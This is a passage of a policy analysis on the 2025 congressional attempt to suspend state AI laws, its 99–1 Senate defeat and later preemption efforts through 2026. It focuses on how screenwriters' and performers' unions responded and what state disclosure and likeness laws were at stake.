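Courts have not settled whether federal copyright law forbids training AI on works without a license. WGAW told the California legislators that unlicensed training is "not fair use", the exception that allows some uses of a work without permission. Two federal judges in California had ruled the other way in June 2025, in suits by book authors. However, one found that Anthropic's copying of pirated books was not protected, and the other said that plaintiffs with better evidence of market harm would often win. WGAW also joined a brief supporting the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. An appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters in September 2026 but distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times reported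 in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

None of these cases gives copyright owners a simple way to find out what a developer has used. The committee noted that an owner can learn whether a work is in a training set only by filing a lawsuit, which most artists cannot afford. A state disclosure law could give owners this information without deciding whether training is legal, but the moratorium would have left them without it.

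### Fifty sets of rules or none

R Street, like other supporters of the moratorium, objected to the patchwork of state AI laws, but that objection is not very persuasive for likeness laws. States have long had different rules on the use of a person's name and face, and national advertisers and film studios have worked under them. A company can avoid most of the trouble by getting consent.

Disclosure laws cost more to comply with. The coalition against AB 412 said that the bill would "disproportionately disadvantage smaller AI companies and startups", and that searching training data for every registered work was not feasible. Business groups made up most of the opposition, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Creative Commons, two nonprofits that often oppose stricter copyright rules, also opposed it. The burden would be heavier if several states had different search and reporting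 requirements. However, one state's law can provide much of the benefit nationwide, because a studio that learns under California law which films a developer used does not need to be told again in other states.

The Human Artistry Campaign answered the patchwork objection by saying that Congress typically sets a federal baseline before overriding the states. When Congress overrode state copyright law, for example, it gave authors a full set of federal rights in return. But there are exceptions. In 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airline fares while also ending federal control of them. In 1998 it imposed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, with no federal tax in their place. Supporters of the AI moratorium could fairly point to the growth of the internet under that ban. But Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016, which is a reason to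 doubt that a five- or ten-year pause on AI laws would have ended on schedule.

The NO FAKES Act might be a more acceptable trade. It would also preempt future state laws on digital replicas, according to Piracy Monitor, and the record labels support it strongly. Performers would lose some state protection but gain a national right. The moratorium would have taken away state protection and given them nothing in return, and I don't think the inconvenience of differing likeness laws comes close to justifying that. For screenwriters, the loss would have been smaller and harder to measure, because it consisted mostly of laws that states had not yet passed.

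Judging from the moratorium's wording and from labor law, union contracts would probably have stayed in force. The moratorium targeted state laws, while a collective bargaining agreement is a private contract that a union enforces through arbitration or, if necessary, under federal labor law. The writers' contract with the studios would therefore still have prevented a company from treating AI output as a writer's work. The compromise's condition on common law should not have changed this, since federal law governs such agreements. State contract law governs an individual writer's deal with a studio, but a court would be unlikely to treat a promise the studio chose to make as an undue burden on AI.

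People without a union contract had the most to lose. AB 2602, for instance, voids a digital replica clause only when the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union, so suspending it would have had little effect on SAG-AFTRA members but would have removed a protection from nonunion actors who signed without a lawyer.

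## The Senate's 99–1 vote and the later attempts to override state laws

On the afternoon of Monday, 30 June 2025, the moratorium looked more likely to survive than it had for weeks. Blackburn, one of its leading Republican critics, had agreed with Cruz over the weekend on a five-year version with exceptions. The Senate had by then begun its "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before final passage of a reconciliation bill. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported that Republicans "appeared closer to retaining" the provision in modified form.

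### How the compromise collapsed

Cantwell and Markey introduced an amendment that day to delete the provision, and the AFL-CIO urged senators to support it. By the evening Blackburn had changed sides and was leading the amendment with Cantwell. She withdrew less than 24 hours after the deal, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. In a statement quoted by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, Blackburn called Cruz's language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

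The operative part of the amendment, in the U.S. Senate text, reads "Strike section 40012." Deleting the whole section removed the $500 million in new AI money along with the condition on state laws. Susan Collins of Maine also sponsored the amendment, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. A third Republican, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Andy Kim later added their names, according to the Congressional Record.

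Cruz spoke about AI on the Senate floor at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025). He said that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and partly blamed "outside interests" for its failure. He then suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, in which senators call out together and no one records individual votes. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios reported. Voting opened at 4:09, and fifteen minutes later the Senate had adopted the amendment 99–1. The Congressional Record (2025) lists it as Amendment No. 2814 and the roll call as Vote No. 363. Cruz voted to strike the provision, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

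The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. Three Republicans, Tillis, Collins and Rand Paul of Kentucky, voted against it (Chamblee and Perez, 2025, *Senate Passes the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*). Tillis had also cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 votes to 214, and Trump signed it the next day.

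### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

The moratorium had far more support in the Senate than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz, its author, voted to delete it, and his party had seemed close to keeping it the previous afternoon. He had conceded by 4 a.m., as his offer of a voice vote shows. Senators who still liked the idea could gain nothing by voting no, and would have been on record opposing an amendment that Blackburn was presenting as a defense of children.

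The contest was much closer than the 99–1 vote. Andrews counted four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had openly opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate. Democrats and their allies had 47 votes, based on their total in a party-line vote on energy credits a few minutes after the AI amendment. Together with the four Republicans, they had 51, a bare majority. Without Blackburn they would have had 50, and a tied vote defeats an amendment. This count is rough, because other Republicans might have joined them or the compromise might have won over some of the four. But it may explain why Cruz tried so hard to satisfy Blackburn in particular.

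Republicans also had a reason to drop the moratorium that had nothing to do with AI. Trump wanted to sign the bill by 4 July, and some conservatives were uneasy about voting for it with the AI provision included. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* called the provision "a major sticking point" for them. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among those who said they would not approve a final bill that contained it. The House vote on 3 July was so close that the bill would have failed on a tie if two more Republicans had switched sides. Dropping the moratorium therefore gave senators who cared mostly about the tax cuts a better chance of passing them.

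The 99–1 vote was not a rejection of preemption itself. Blackburn's statement said that states must stay free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation", and gave the Kids Online Safety Act as an example. She objected to removing state protections before federal ones were in place, since the federal ones might never come. Cantwell said after the vote that it gave Congress room to write a national framework. Both positions leave open a later federal law that overrides state laws, and the debate turned next to that possibility.

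*Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, a libertarian and plainly disappointed article in Reason, said that Blackburn had "reneged". That fairly describes what she did to Cruz, although the compromise had drawn objections almost as soon as it appeared.

### What moved the senators

Blackburn's reasons matter most. In her floor speech she said that the Senate had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". She said Congress had failed to pass online privacy legislation, the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act, a bill on labeling the origin of digital content and protecting labeled work from unauthorized AI use. "But you know who has passed it?" she asked. "It is our states." The unions had made almost the same argument in their letter of 18 June, but so had many others, and Blackburn had already spent years on the federal bills she listed.

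Her reasons for abandoning the deal are harder to establish, since politicians tailor their public explanations to an audience. The Daily Caller News Foundation attributed her withdrawal to an outcry from child-safety advocates, Republican governors and House Republicans. They warned that the compromise still endangered consumer protection, children's online safety and safeguards against the unauthorized use of a person's identity. The last concern is the creative sector's argument about likenesses, which Blackburn gave prominence. The full title of *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) also mentions "Tennessee Creators & Kids".

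State officials probably had the widest influence on Republicans, because Republican senators can ignore the AFL-CIO more easily than they can ignore a governor of their own party. Cantwell's summary of the campaign, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* adds a letter from more than 260 state lawmakers. Brown and O'Brien (2025) also credited the states in the headline of their Associated Press article, *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

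Axios reported that some Republicans thought their states had valuable AI rules, and that some disliked that the moratorium put popular broadband grants at risk. A senator from a rural state could have opposed the moratorium to protect the grants without having a view on AI regulation.

Creative groups also lobbied, and some had a natural connection to Blackburn, whose state is the center of the country music business. McAnally, the executive director of Songwriters of North America, wrote that the provision would leave songwriters without adequate recourse "when their work or likeness is exploited by AI". Hendrix listed unions among the moratorium's opponents, alongside consumer, civil rights and faith-based organizations. This lobbying plausibly helped keep "creators" in Blackburn's explanation.

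There is very little evidence that the writers' guilds influenced the vote. Neither Blackburn's statement nor Cantwell's account of the campaign mentions them. Cantwell's staff did include WGAE's appeal to phone senators in their collection of criticism, but Cantwell had already opposed the moratorium for weeks. Calls from WGAE members may have reached other offices, though nobody has published a count. No document shows WGAW lobbying on the moratorium. The protections Blackburn discussed also concerned voices and faces more than scripts, so musicians and performers probably influenced her more than screenwriters did.

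### The defense bill

Supporters of preemption did not give up. Soon after the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said, "We're still gonna work it." In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. Republicans then looked to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes it nearly every year, so it attracts proposals that might fail on their own.

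The opposition was much the same as in June. Attorneys general of both parties asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, citing scams and chatbots that engage children inappropriately, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language and cited the 99–1 vote as a precedent. The Directors Guild of America (2025) said in a statement on 25 November that states should remain free to fight harms including deepfakes and intellectual property theft.

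Congressional leaders released their compromise defense bill without the moratorium on the weekend of 6 December. Two days later, the arts and media unions of the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO (DPE) welcomed the omission in *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025). The statement names eleven unions, including WGAE but not WGAW, which is outside the DPE.

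This is the clearest statement on preemption with WGAE's name on it. The unions said that state laws protected "creative professionals and union journalists" from deepfakes and provided transparency about AI, and that no equivalent federal guardrails existed. They also said they supported federal legislation that would "establish predictability and uniformity". The moratorium's supporters said they wanted uniformity too, so the disagreement was about timing and content. The unions called stopping the states before Congress had acted "an invitation for lawlessness". They did not say whether states should be able to go further than a federal law once Congress had passed one, a question that became more pressing in 2026.

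### WGAW and the SANDBOX Act

The next day, 9 December, WGAW signed a different letter, which the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) organized to oppose Cruz's SANDBOX Act. WGAE did not sign it. CADE's *Civil society coalition urges US Congress to reject SANDBOX Act exemptions* reports that more than 80 organizations took part.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product without following some of the usual rules. Under Cruz's bill, as the coalition described it, an AI company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from federal regulations. The agency responsible for the rule would have a limited time to decide. If it missed the deadline, the White House office could go ahead without it. If it refused, the company could appeal and the office could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten.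 The office would also send Congress a list of waived rules that it thought should be permanently changed or repealed, which Congress would consider under a fast-track procedure with limited debate.

The coalition called this "a moratorium by another name". The comparison is partly right because both proposals would relieve AI companies of rules for up to a decade without replacing those rules. But the 2025 moratorium concerned state laws, while the SANDBOX Act concerned federal ones. A company with a federal waiver would still ordinarily have to obey California law, although the coalition thought the bill's wording was broad enough to reach further. WGAW's signature is good evidence that it opposed exempting AI companies from federal rules, but it isn't a position on preemption.

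The Writers Guild of America West includes the SANDBOX letter in its public list of policy documents. As of early 2026, the list had nothing on the defense bill.

### The executive order

On 11 December, after Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order against them that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to IATSE, the order provided for federal investigations and lawsuits over state AI laws, and directed agencies to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration disliked. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), House members who had seen reports of a draft objected that it would use part of the BEAD broadband funds for this purpose. Cruz had tried to pressure states in the same way through the budget bill.

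An executive order is weaker than the moratorium would have been, because a president can instruct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state statute. Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told the Associated Press that a president "can't just preempt state laws without going through the democratic process". The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant might still discourage a legislature, but it does not seem to have discouraged many. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing the laws Trump had warned them against.

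IATSE said it was "deeply alarmed" and repeated the DPE unions' phrase about lawlessness. Neither writers' guild appears to have issued its own statement on the order. The DPE unions had urged the administration on 8 December to "reconsider similar attempts" to limit the states, so WGAE was committed to opposing the general idea three days before Trump signed the order. The day he signed it, WGAE posted *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025), a message to members about Disney's decision to license hundreds of characters to OpenAI's video generator, which was a more immediate concern for many screenwriters than an order about state law. In it, the guild accused companies including OpenAI of having stolen "vast libraries" of work that guild members had created.

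The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, was also exploring whether it could preempt state AI laws under its existing powers. California's attorney general and 23 others filed comments against the idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). WGAW writes to the FCC often. Its list of filings includes ones on media ownership in August 2025 and a television merger in January 2026, but none on the AI inquiry. Because WGAW is a regular filer there, this omission is slightly stronger evidence about its priorities than its absence from an AFL-CIO letter.

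### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published an AI policy framework and asked Congress to turn it into law. It was a more serious offer than the moratorium because it promised national standards, including child-safety rules, in exchange for preempting the states' own.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* somewhat overstates the actors' reaction. SAG-AFTRA welcomed the framework as a whole, but the words "strongly support" referred to its call for a federal law against the abuse of digital replicas. The union also asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. Its statement, as TheWrap quoted it, did not mention the framework's preemption of state AI laws. SAG-AFTRA had opposed the 2025 moratorium, but the two positions are not necessarily inconsistent, since the framework offered performers the federal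 protection that the moratorium lacked.

Screenwriters had less to gain. SAG-AFTRA agreed with the White House that courts should settle disputes over training on copyrighted work "without the need for new legislation". Leaving these disputes to the courts serves screenwriters poorly because they usually lack the copyright they would need to sue. It also would not create the federal disclosure law that, according to Written By, WGAW had endorsed.

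Neither writers' guild appears to have responded to the framework in its own name. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reported in April that union leaders had criticized the framework's call to overturn state AI rules, but it did not show that the guilds were among them. The closest WGAW came to a public position on preemption that spring was signing the Economic Policy Institute letter, which favored leaving room for state rules.

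### The House bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it also contained federal rules, including a requirement that the largest developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements.

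The draft was much milder for performers than the 2025 proposal. A law against releasing a fake recording of a singer concerns the use of AI, so most likeness laws would probably have survived. Screenwriters would have fared worse. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would probably also have blocked AB 412, the stronger disclosure bill that WGAW supported, because it too put duties on developers about training data. AB 412 was four days away from its first committee vote in the state Senate. Although the draft's preemption was narrower and shorter than the 2025 proposal's, it would have blocked the kind of state law that mattered most to screenwriters, and the new federal safety rules would not have replaced that protection.

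Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Labor groups and parts of the industry also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Society of Composers & Lyricists signed a letter urging Representative Lori Trahan to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws, according to its *SCL Signs onto Letter to Rep. Lori Trahan*. Neither writers' guild is known to have taken a position on the draft.

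Obernolte and Trahan reworked part of the June draft over seven weeks and introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill has a smaller preemption clause, according to a release collected by Capitol Releases, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed it. Its uniform national standard covers transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk. The standard would probably not override AB 2013, since a summary of training data has little to do with catastrophic risk, although developers might argue that "transparency" includes such summaries. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and is still pending there. Like the NO FAKES Act, it will expire with this Congress unless both chambers pass it.
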